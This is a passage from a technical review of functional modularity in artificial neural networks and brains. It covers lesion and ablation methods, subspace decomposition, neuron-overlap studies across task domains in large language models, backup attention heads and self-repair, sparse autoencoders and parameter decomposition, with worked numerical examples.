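In *Dynamics of specialization*, the amount of wiring was one of several factors that affected how much modules specialized. They specialized less when the two digits tended to be the same, because each digit was then a strong clue to the other, and more when each module received letters from a different set. If both modules received both digits, module size became the most important factor, and modules specialized only when they were too small to recognize both digits alone. When each module had its own output and the more confident one gave the answer, networks often developed a main decision-making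 module that could identify both digits. None of the three measures was designed to detect this kind of division of labour.

Specialization also changed within a single trial. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. With noisy pictures it kept falling, because each time step brought more information worth sharing. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules began to specialize in the digit that was already visible. Similarly, the two coupled parts described earlier would have appeared independent if measured before their first exchange.

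These are small networks trained on an artificial task, so the thresholds probably don't apply to brains. But the task was unusually favourable to specialization. If even here the modules specialized only when there were almost no connections between them, then a map showing moderately separate groups of neurons is weak evidence that the groups have separate functions.

#### When one module does all the work

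Too few connections can also prevent a useful division of labour. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* (2021) describes two-module networks that had to decide whether two moving patterns, separated by a delay, belonged to the same learned category. One module received the patterns and the other produced the response. When the rules about which units could communicate were too strict, a network sometimes solved the whole task inside one module.

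This is compatible with Béna and Goodman's results. In their main experiment, each module received only one digit, so neither could solve the task alone. In the decision task, both patterns entered through the same module, which could in principle do everything except pass on the answer.

The team's final networks had sparse connections between modules and kept inhibition within each module. The team chose these rules because they reliably produced modules with different patterns of activity. The modules' resemblance to two areas of the monkey brain is therefore partly a result of that choice, which makes it weaker evidence that wiring alone explains the difference between those areas.

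Networks trained under the same rules still differed. Of 50 networks, 41 learned the task. When the team weakened the connections from the output module back to the input module, the input module's signal about whether the patterns matched changed significantly in 17 of the 41. The others had presumably learned to produce that signal in some other way. As with the simulated lobster circuits, networks with different internal arrangements can perform equally well, so lesioning one network may reveal little about another.

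### Clusters and dynamical motifs

Researchers can also train a network on many tasks without building in any modules, and see what develops. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks that were modelled on laboratory experiments and required abilities such as working memory, decision-making and categorization. After training, many units formed clusters that were active in particular groups of tasks. Removing a cluster impaired performance on the tasks that relied on it.

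To find the clusters, they measured how much a unit's activity varied across the trials of each task. For tasks A and B, the fractional task variance is

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.8, and a unit with equal variance in both tasks scores 0.

The clusters depended on the fixed function that each unit applies to its summed input. They appeared with softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, but not with tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1. One plausible reason is that a strong negative input makes a softplus unit output almost zero, so the network can switch off a group of units during tasks that don't use them. The same input makes a tanh unit output about −1, which still strongly affects other units.

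Saha and colleagues later reproduced this difference in their networks trained on 11 tasks. They call the two unrelated tasks from that experiment Anti (respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus) and DM1 (report the stronger of two stimuli). With softplus, 74 percent of units had a fractional task variance above 0.5 or below -0.5, compared with 30 percent with tanh. Yang's team had already concluded from this difference that tanh networks lacked modular structure and that researchers should study them through the joint activity of all their units.

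Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo took this approach in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024). A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern in how a network's activity changes over time that carries out a particular computation. One motif, the ring attractor, is a circle of stable states. If an input moves the activity to a point on the circle, the activity stays there after the input ends, so the network can store a direction. Another motif, the decision boundary, sends activity to one of two outcomes depending on which side of the boundary it starts.

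Networks reused these motifs. For example, several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring attractor. In networks whose units could only have positive outputs, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and lesioning a cluster impaired the corresponding computations. Trained networks could also learn new tasks quickly by recombining their existing motifs.

If two tasks share a ring attractor, damage to it will impair both, so researchers will find no dissociation between the tasks. The network may still be highly modular, with modules for memory and comparison rather than for whole tasks.

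### Three ways to look for separate subspaces

Driscoll and colleagues also suggested that tanh networks have functional structure that doesn't line up with individual units. Saha and colleagues tested this in 2026 with a method that looks for modules at three levels. It takes the activity h of all the units in a layer and multiplies it by a matrix Q (unrelated to the modularity index):

z = Q·h

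The new coordinates z fall into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual block for everything else. The levels differ in what the matrix may do:

- A permutation only changes the order of the units, so it can assign whole units to A or B but can't mix them.
- An orthogonal transformation rotates the space of activity and preserves all lengths and angles.
- An invertible linear transformation can also stretch and shear the space, up to a limit, and can be reversed without losing information.

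Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is invertible, so each level includes the previous one.

Two imaginary units show the difference. Let a be a quantity needed for task A, and b one needed for task B. If the units' activities are a + b and a − b, assigning each unit to a task can't separate a from b, but a rotation by 45 degrees can, much as adding and subtracting firing rates separated an object's identity from its position in the earlier example. If the activities are instead a + b and b, then a affects only unit 1, while b affects both units equally. The directions along which a and b change the activities are then 45 degrees apart, and no rotation can align them with perpendicular axes, because rotations preserve angles. A linear transformation can, by subtracting the second activity from the first to recover a.

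To test a decomposition in the recurrent networks, the team ran the network on new trials and removed one block at every time step. This meant transforming the activity, setting the block to zero, transforming the rest back and letting the network continue. They then calculated the double dissociation index mentioned earlier:

index = smaller selective drop − larger collateral drop

A selective drop is the loss of accuracy on the task that the removed block was meant to serve, and a collateral drop is the loss on the other task. If the result is negative, the team sets the index to zero, so a slight failure to dissociate the tasks gets the same score as a complete one.

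#### Results in recurrent networks

For Anti and DM1, the scores were:

| What the team removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| The most specialized units for each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised the score in tanh networks only to 0.08, so a poor choice of units does not fully explain the low score.

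In softplus networks, the linear map scored 0.70, lower than the rotation. Linear maps include all rotations, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The search evidently didn't find the best linear map, and the other scores may also understate how well the tasks can be separated.

The scores are also hard to compare with a perfect 1. A response in these tasks counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that guessed directions at random would be right about 20 percent of the time. Before the ablation, the networks were right more than 95 percent of the time. If ablation reduced them to guessing, the index could reach only about 0.75. Compared with that maximum, 0.73 is nearly complete separation, and 0.47 is a little over 60 percent of the maximum.

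A second experiment used a task from Mante and colleagues, in which a network sees moving coloured dots and reports either their motion or their colour, depending on a cue. Here neither units nor rotations produced a dissociation. Only linear maps did:

| What the team removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
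| Residual | 72% | 72% |

The smaller selective drop is 31 percentage points and the larger collateral drop is about 4, so these averages give an index of about 0.28. Averaging the index over the ten networks instead gives 0.26. Chance is 50 percent, so perfect separation would have given about 0.37. Removing the residual impaired each judgement by about 15 points, so the network also depends on shared or redundant activity that the method assigns to neither task.

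#### Did the method create the separation?

The team trained the subspaces to separate the tasks. Each block had to contain enough information for a simple linear readout to perform its task, and the team kept the version from training that scored best on an approximate measure of selective damage. A high score therefore means that a search can find a good separation, not that the network's activity is already divided.

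Two controls make it unlikely that the transformation's flexibility alone explains the separation. For each of the ten networks in the motion and colour experiment, the team tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the trained map but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009. Training on shuffled targets gave an index of 0.010. A freely chosen transformation still raises other problems of interpretation.

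The method also failed on overlapping tasks. DlyDM1 is the same as DM1 except that a delay separates the two stimuli, so the network must remember the first one. CtxDM1 requires the same comparison as DM1, but the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the best settings, comparing either task with DM1 gave an index of at most 0.052.

Saha and colleagues call these pairs nonmodular, but the index could hardly have given another result, because DlyDM1 requires everything that DM1 requires. Unless the network had learned the comparison twice, no lesion could impair DM1 and spare DlyDM1, however well the network separated comparison from memory. If Driscoll's account is right, a better test would look for one subspace for comparing stimuli and another for remembering them.

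The motion and colour networks also showed that information can be read from a direction in a network even when the network's answers don't depend on that direction alone. With an older technique, the team found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (it explained 77 percent of the variance) and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

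### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to networks that other researchers had trained on images and text. In vision networks, they looked for separate subspaces for an image's content, such as the objects and their layout, and its style, such as texture and colour. In language models, they looked for separate subspaces for syntax (the grammatical form of a sentence) and semantics (its meaning).

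Their abstract says that these functions dissociate under ablation, but the experiments tested retrieval. The team found an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its content or style. They trained the transformation on 640,000 images, made by redrawing each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings. The test images combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so each image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99.

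In one network, Swin-Base, a permutation barely separated style from content. With a rotation, neighbours in the style subspace shared an image's style 7.2 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did, and with a linear map, 16.1 times as often. The corresponding ratios for content were 2.6 and 5.3. Most other families of vision network gave similar results, but ResNets, a widely used type, showed little separation at any level.

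The method also failed in two cases where it should fail. With randomly shuffled labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. When the team tried to separate pictures of handwritten digits into content and digit category, the category subspace was no better than the content subspace at finding images of the same category. This makes sense because information that identifies the exact picture also identifies the digit.

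For language, the team used 627 sentences. For each one, another language model wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntactic subspace was much better than the semantic one at finding a sentence with the same structure. On the strictest test, the semantic subspace succeeded only 6 percent as often after a linear map, and 67 percent as often after a permutation. The semantic subspace was better at finding paraphrases, but this is less impressive because paraphrases often share words.

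Retrieval shows that the right transformation can separate the two kinds of information, but not that the network uses them separately. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a direction carried information that the output hardly depended on. The obvious next experiment, which Saha and colleagues suggest, is to remove the content subspace and check whether the network can no longer recognize objects but can still judge textures. Until someone does this, the evidence for separate modifiability is much stronger in the recurrent networks than in the vision and language models.

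The team also used the subspaces to predict human brain activity. Style predicted activity better than content in V1 and V2 but worse in higher visual areas. In areas that respond to language, semantics predicted activity better than syntax, but the language model's undivided activity predicted it best. Like other matches between networks and brain activity, these results are only correlations.

If brains have modules of this kind, ordinary lesions would be a poor way to find them. A stroke or a drug affects neurons that are close together, and losing even one neuron can disrupt two functions, as in the earlier example of identity and position.

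### Shared neurons in monkeys and mice

Recordings from animals support the idea that the same neurons contribute to several operations. The 2021 study of sequential decisions also included recordings from two monkeys doing the category task. A monkey saw moving dots, waited one second and saw a second set. It released a lever if both directions belonged to the same category. Otherwise, it held the lever until a third, matching set appeared and then released it.

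The team compared the prefrontal cortex with two parietal areas, LIP and MIP. Many neurons in all three areas responded differently to matching and nonmatching patterns: 104 of 145 in the prefrontal cortex, 35 of 53 in LIP and 60 of 66 in MIP. MIP had the largest share of these neurons, but its neurons were equally active before the monkey released the lever on both kinds of trial, which suggests that they were preparing the hand movement rather than making the decision. Responses to matching and nonmatching patterns also diverged earlier in the prefrontal cortex than in either parietal area.

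Neurons in LIP and the prefrontal cortex carried information about both the remembered category and the visible one, but they combined it differently. In LIP, the two effects came closer to simply adding up. This is not enough to detect a match. Let s and t be the categories of the first and second patterns, each either +1 or −1, and suppose a neuron's firing rate is

20 + 5·s + 5·t

Matching pairs give rates of 30 and 10, and nonmatching pairs give 20 and 20. Both average 20, and the two averages would be equal for any neuron that only adds the two effects. If the rate also contains the term 5·s·t, matching pairs give 35 and 15, while nonmatching pairs give 15 and 15. The averages are then 25 and 15, so the neuron's activity carries some information about whether the patterns match.

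Neurons that combined the categories in this nonlinear way were more common in the prefrontal cortex. Their activity also differed between the monkeys' correct and incorrect responses, while that of neurons selective only for matching did not clearly do so. The team couldn't silence only these neurons in a monkey, but it could silence similar units in the artificial networks. Silencing the more nonlinear half of the output module's units impaired performance more than silencing the less nonlinear half. According to *Distributed functions*, the difference remained when the team left out the units that projected directly to the response. This is good evidence that the networks relied more on the more nonlinear units, and it makes a similar role for the monkeys' neurons more plausible.

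Here the neurons that matter most for the decision are the ones that mix the two inputs. Keeping the inputs in independent subspaces is useful for remembering or reporting them, but comparing them requires combining them, and a method that detects only separation could overlook the neurons that do this.

Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues studied sharing across tasks more directly in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025). Monkeys switched between three tasks. In two of them, they judged the colour of an object and answered with an eye movement, along a different axis in each task. In the third, they judged the object's shape and answered along the same axis as in one of the colour tasks.

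The tasks shared subspaces as one would expect from this design. The same subspace represented colour in both colour tasks, and tasks that used the same responses shared a subspace for the eye movement. During a task, activity appeared first in the relevant sensory subspace and then in the relevant motor subspace. As the monkeys worked out which task they were doing, they engaged the subspaces it required.

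This resembles the reuse of motifs in Driscoll's networks. It implies that removing the colour subspace should impair both colour tasks and spare the shape task, while removing one motor subspace should impair every task that uses those eye movements. But the evidence comes from recordings, and the prediction is still hard to test because current tools for silencing neurons don't target a subspace of their joint activity.

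Osako, Sur and colleagues (2026) describe neurons in the mouse prefrontal cortex that hold either a stimulus or a plan. If the same neurons can do both, silencing them would disrupt memory for the stimulus on some trials and preparation for the response on others. An experimenter who tested only one kind of trial would then identify only one of the neurons' two functions.

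## Neurons and attention heads in language models

Language models should be well suited to finding out which parts do what, because an experimenter can easily silence one chosen neuron and repeat a trial exactly. In a mouse, the first is rarely possible and the second never is.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to each list, and neurons then process each list separately and add the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

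Neurons and attention heads add their outputs to a running total, so researchers can estimate how much each one raised or lowered the score of the right answer. After "The keys on the cabinet", for example, one head might add 3 units to the score of "are" and a neuron might subtract 1. A few components seem to have a specific job. Some attention heads, for instance, mostly follow a single grammatical relation, though Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, note that they do so imperfectly.

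### Four kinds of task in six models

Brain imaging suggests that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depend on different networks in the human brain. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the same division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks:

- 8 language tasks, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands"
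- 20 formal tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code
- 9 physical tasks, such as deciding whether a rubber duck floats or sinks
- 9 social tasks, such as deciding how someone feels after losing a competition

Each task consisted of minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The team kept only the pairs for which a model got both answers right.

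They then estimated each neuron's importance with a method called attribution patching:

score = (activation on the original input − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation rises by one unit. If a neuron has an activation of 5 after "The keys" and 1 after "The key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8. A neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both inputs or doesn't affect the answer. The score approximates how much the model's preference would change if the experimenter swapped that neuron's activation for its value on the other input, so the experimenter doesn't have to run the model separately for each of more than a million neurons.

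For each task, the team selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for those in different domains. The four domains' neurons were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so the domains do not occupy separate regions of the model.

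The scores are only approximations, so the team also intervened. While a model performed one task, they set the top neurons from another task to the activations they would have had on the alternative input. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
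|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation, but the evidence for social reasoning is weaker. The social neurons overlapped more with one another than with those of other domains, but the difference between the two drops in accuracy was not statistically significant. Disabling neurons from the other domains also lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as disabling the social neurons did.

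The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

### How the tasks and the threshold affect the overlap

The 12.9 percent overlap between tasks in the same domain is smaller than the word "modular" might suggest. If two such tasks have 2,000 top neurons each, they share about 457, less than a quarter of each set. Tasks in different domains, with an overlap of 3.0 percent, share about 117. Two random sets of this size, drawn from 2 million neurons, would share about 2, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

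The contrast between domains also depends on how many neurons the researchers count as important:

| Neurons included | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

Chance can't explain most of the 10.2 percent overlap. Larger sets do overlap more by chance, as Han and colleagues point out, but two random sets of 5 percent would overlap by only 2.6 percent. In the one model where the team repeated the ablations at each threshold, replacing the top 5 percent lowered accuracy by 43 points within domains and by nearly 17 points across them. The most important neurons are therefore fairly specialized, but many of the others contribute to several domains.

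Tasks in the same domain could share neurons because they have the same format or kind of answer, rather than because of the domain itself. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new case.

The team tested part of this explanation by measuring how similar the prompts were. Grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by sentence similarity scored at most 0.39. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the team adjusted for sentence similarity, though the effect was much smaller with the best measure of similarity than with the other three.

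A more direct test keeps the input the same and changes the task. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave five smaller models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked them either to calculate the answer or to write the expression out in words. The two tasks relied on different connections, while calculating with numerals and calculating with number words relied on relatively similar ones. Vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to explain the separation of arithmetic from language.

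#### The comparison with GPT-2

Han and colleagues also ran their analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It got both answers right for 77 percent of the language pairs, but for only 3 percent of the formal pairs, 5 percent of the physical ones and 9 percent of the social ones. GPT-2 did worse on the formal, physical and social pairs than the 25 percent expected from guessing because it usually gave the same answer to both inputs.

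GPT-2's neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The team concluded that the separation depends on being able to solve the tasks. The result shows that the tasks and the method don't produce four clusters in every model. But GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models and was trained differently. Attribution patching also has little difference in behaviour to explain if a model gives the same answer to both inputs. A better comparison would use versions of one model saved before and after it learned each kind of reasoning.

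The team concludes more broadly that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, since it has appeared in both brains and language models. They argue persuasively that saving energy can't be the only possible cause of specialization, because language models don't save energy by keeping neurons quiet. But the six models aren't independent cases, since all are transformers that learned to predict text written by people, which may already keep arithmetic, computer code and stories about people largely apart.

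### Shared neurons that the method can't find

Minimal pairs cancel out whatever the two inputs have in common. Suppose a neuron helps a model read digits and has the same activation for "86 + 15" as for "86 + 16". Its score is zero even if the model relies on it heavily, and replacing its activation with the one from the other input would change nothing. If every domain relied on such neurons, neither the overlap nor the main ablation experiment would reveal it.

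This may explain why replacing the activity of the language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point. The physical and social problems are written in English, so a model has to process the sentences before it can solve them. Han and colleagues suggest that the language neurons in early layers do this and pass the result to the neurons used for reasoning. If the reasoning depended on the language neurons in this way, the drop should have been much larger.

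This is probably because the team scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses between words such as "stand" and "stands". The neurons they found may mostly help with that choice. Other neurons could process the sentence at earlier tokens and serve all four domains. The experiment therefore shows that choosing the right grammatical form is separately modifiable from arithmetic, but it doesn't show that understanding language is.

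### Removing activity and replacing it with misleading activity

The "ablation" in the main experiment replaced the neurons' activity with activity that favored the wrong answer, rather than removing it. This can have a much larger effect than setting the activity to zero, and it can change the model's answer even when the model doesn't need those neurons to answer correctly. Suppose a model answers "are" when its total support for the plural is above zero. After "The keys on the cabinet", one group of neurons adds 2 units and the rest of the model adds 1.5. After "The key on the cabinet", the same group adds −2. Setting the group's contribution to zero in the first sentence leaves 1.5 units, so the model still answers "are". Changing it to −2 leaves −0.5, so the model answers "is".

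Han and colleagues compared three methods in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. In addition to the misleading values, they tried setting the neurons to zero and setting them to their average activation. The drops within each domain, in percentage points, were:

| Domain | Misleading values | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
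| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three methods, the drops were larger within domains than across them, so the evidence for some separation doesn't depend on misleading values, though the size of the separation does. Replacing the physical neurons' values with average values lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points on other physical tasks and 0.6 points on tasks in other domains. Language neurons had a larger effect than formal ones when the team set the neurons to zero, but a smaller effect with the other two methods.

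Each of these methods has drawbacks. Neurons' activations are seldom zero, so setting them to zero can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the neurons' function. Average values are less disruptive but can still be unusual. Misleading values are ones the neurons actually take, and they are best for finding neurons that influence the choice between two answers. However, they are a poor measure of how much the model would lose without those neurons.

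### Earlier searches for a language system

Han's study followed two others that found less separation. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging. They showed models sentences and lists of nonsense words, and selected the units whose activity differed most between the two. Zeroing these units impaired language more than zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units. According to Han and colleagues, the method gave mixed results when AlKhamissi's team used it to look for reasoning units.

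Hanna and colleagues doubt even the language result. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to pick these units, and setting them to zero can damage everything a model does. A random set of units would include few of them, so it makes a poor comparison. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a second comparison, with the units least active during a task, but these would be even less likely to include units with very large activations. A better control would be units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

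Hanna's team looked for whole circuits instead. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) had distinguished formal competence, what someone needs to produce and understand a language, from functional competence, the other thinking needed to use language in the world. Using this distinction, the team tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and a set of functional ones, such as tracking which box contains an apple.

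A circuit here is a set of connections between heads and blocks of neurons that is enough to perform a task. To test one, the team gave every connection outside it the activity from a misleading input. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's result − misleading result) / (full model's result − misleading result)

If the full model prefers the right answer by 5 units, the misleading input gives −5 and the circuit gives 3.5, the faithfulness is (3.5 + 5)/(5 + 5), or 0.85. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. This test is stronger than ablating a few neurons because it shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient.

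The circuits didn't form a single language system. The median overlap between two formal circuits was 0.15, compared with 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. But when the team ran each circuit on the other tasks, the median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, and only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two kinds, depending on which kind of circuit was run on which kind of task. Even so, a faithfulness of 0.11 means that a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The team found a clearer separation between formal and functional tasks with circuits made of individual neurons.

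These results can be reconciled with Han's. Han's team compared only the top 0.1 percent of neurons, whereas Hanna's neuron circuits had to be large enough to perform a task and were closer to a quarter of the model. In Han's data, the contrast between domains shrank as the sets of neurons grew. Both studies are consistent with a few specialized neurons working together with many shared ones.

Overlap can also be low when two circuits depend heavily on the same few connections. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 5. Their overlap is 5/195, or less than 3 percent, but if those 5 carry most of the signal, damaging them will impair both tasks. Kisako and colleagues suspect something like this in their own data and warn that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms are independent.

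They also tested a pair of tasks in which language and arithmetic seemed likely to share a circuit. In one, the model had to find which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to find the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence such as "many students study". Both require working out a structure, but neither task's circuit did the other task well. This may be because the models don't do arithmetic in the steps a person would. The circuit for calculating the answer also didn't fully reproduce the model's performance at finding the first step.

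### Syntax and meaning in the same neurons

Separation between language and arithmetic doesn't imply that syntax and meaning are separate within language. Let s be a quantity that matters for syntax, m one that matters for meaning, and q one that matters for arithmetic. Three neurons might have the activities

neuron 1 = s + m

neuron 2 = s − m

neuron 3 = q

Silencing neurons 1 and 2 impairs both syntax and meaning but spares arithmetic, and silencing neuron 3 does the reverse. Language and arithmetic therefore dissociate at the level of neurons, but no single neuron carries only syntax or only meaning. Separating those two would require subspaces like the ones Saha and colleagues looked for.

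Han's experiment could not have settled the question, because it grouped syntax and word meaning in the same domain. Only one of its eight language tasks, naming the category that roses or sapphires belong to, was mainly about meaning. Hanna and colleagues included a similar task and got an ambiguous result. The task's circuit overlapped most with the circuits for keeping track of people and objects, but the task grouped with the grammatical ones when they compared which circuits could perform it.

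### Heads that compensate for a missing head

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because the rest of the model may compensate for its absence. A well-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like "After John and Mary sat down to lunch, John passed the salt to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

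Wang's team traced the answer to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. But when the team removed the name movers, the model still did the task nearly as well, because other heads that had contributed little before, which the team called "backup name movers", began to copy the name instead.

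McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar self-repair in a larger model. When they removed whole layers of attention heads, later layers partly compensated. Self-repair also appeared in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so rewards a network for having backups. Dropout alone therefore can't explain self-repair.

Suppose a model scores "Mary" 7 units higher than "John", and one head contributes 3 of those units. A later head normally contributes nothing, but adds 2 units in favor of "Mary" when the first head is switched off. Switching off the first head therefore lowers the difference by only 1 unit, even though that head normally contributes 3.

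| What the experimenter does | Preference for "Mary" | Apparent effect of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | |
| Removes the head | 6 | 1 |
| Removes it and holds the later head at its usual activity | 4 | 3 |
| Makes it support "John" by 3 units, with no reaction from the later head | 1 | 6 |

The first result measures how much the model depends on the head once the rest of the model has adjusted. The second measures what the head contributes in normal operation. The third measures how much the head could distort the model's output. A researcher who reports only "the effect of the head" could mean any of the three. Removing the later head alone would have no effect, so its role appears only when the first head is missing, as with compensation in nervous systems.

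Normalization can partly compensate for the removal of a head, even without a backup head. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the last token's list of numbers by their overall size. Suppose that list has a part pointing towards the right answer, with a size of 6, and an unrelated part at right angles to it, with a size of 4. The overall size is √(6² + 4²), or 7.21, so the normalized support for the answer is 6/7.21, or 0.83. If a head supplied 3 of the 6 units, it contributed 3/7.21, or 0.42. Removing the head also reduces the overall size to 5, so the support becomes 3/5, or 0.60. The measured drop is 0.23, little more than half of the head's contribution.

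Self-repair also makes a small drop in accuracy hard to interpret. Accuracy barely fell when Han's team set the physical neurons to their average values. Those neurons may have mattered little, or others may have taken over. Holding later neurons at their usual activity during the ablation would help distinguish between these explanations.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind such experiments. One is that changing a component's activity doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. They criticize Wang's paper for leaving its assumptions unstated, although Wang's team did report the backup heads that violate this one. None of the 10 papers they examined closely had a section on its assumptions. Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, so the count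 doesn't show how common the omission is. But a reader who doesn't know whether later heads were free to react can't tell whether an effect of 1 unit means that a head contributed 1 unit or 3.

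## Components chosen by the analyst, directions and pieces of weights

Experiments that ablate neurons or attention heads can only separate functions that correspond to those units, and many researchers now doubt that the functions of language models do so. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes how the field moved from single neurons to directions in a model's activity, and then to pieces of its weights. The analyst now chooses the parts instead of accepting those that the architecture provides. This can reveal operations spread over many neurons, but the parts may reflect the method more than the network.

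### More features than neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or a word being someone's name. If one neuron responds to several unrelated features, ablating it disturbs everything that depends on any of them.

Sometimes a rotation is enough to separate the features, as with the two units in the earlier example whose activities were a + b and a − b. An experimenter can then remove a and leave b intact, which isn't possible by silencing either unit. But a rotation can't separate every feature if the network has more features than units. In superposition, a network represents the extra features by giving them directions that overlap. Two units could hold three features with directions 120 degrees apart. To read each feature, the network measures how far the activity extends along that feature's direction and sets negative values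 to zero. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with a strength of 1, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are equally active, they cancel and every result is 0. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the same condition. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train on a model's activity, usually with many more hidden units than the layer it studies. It turns the activity x into a list of hidden values f, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild x from f. In a common version, training minimizes

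(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The second term discourages the autoencoder from using many hidden units at once, and λ sets how strongly. For the two units above, an autoencoder with three hidden units could learn the three directions and use only one of them for most inputs. Researchers treat each hidden unit as a candidate feature.

Christensen and Smith credit this approach with uncovering thousands of highly interpretable concepts but say it offers no clear definition of a feature. A larger autoencoder may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. Lin and Liu describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, perhaps only because the larger autoencoder had found more. Leask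 and colleagues also found that features from the larger autoencoder could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one, which makes it hard to argue that the larger one's features are the network's basic units.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a network's weights rather than its activity, because the weights help carry out the computation and the activity is its product. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to split up the weights in the four layers of a small language model.

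Their method writes each matrix of weights as a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two pieces:

- The piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) adds the two inputs, doubles the result and sends it to both outputs.
- The piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) sends the difference between the inputs to the first output, and the negative of that difference to the second.

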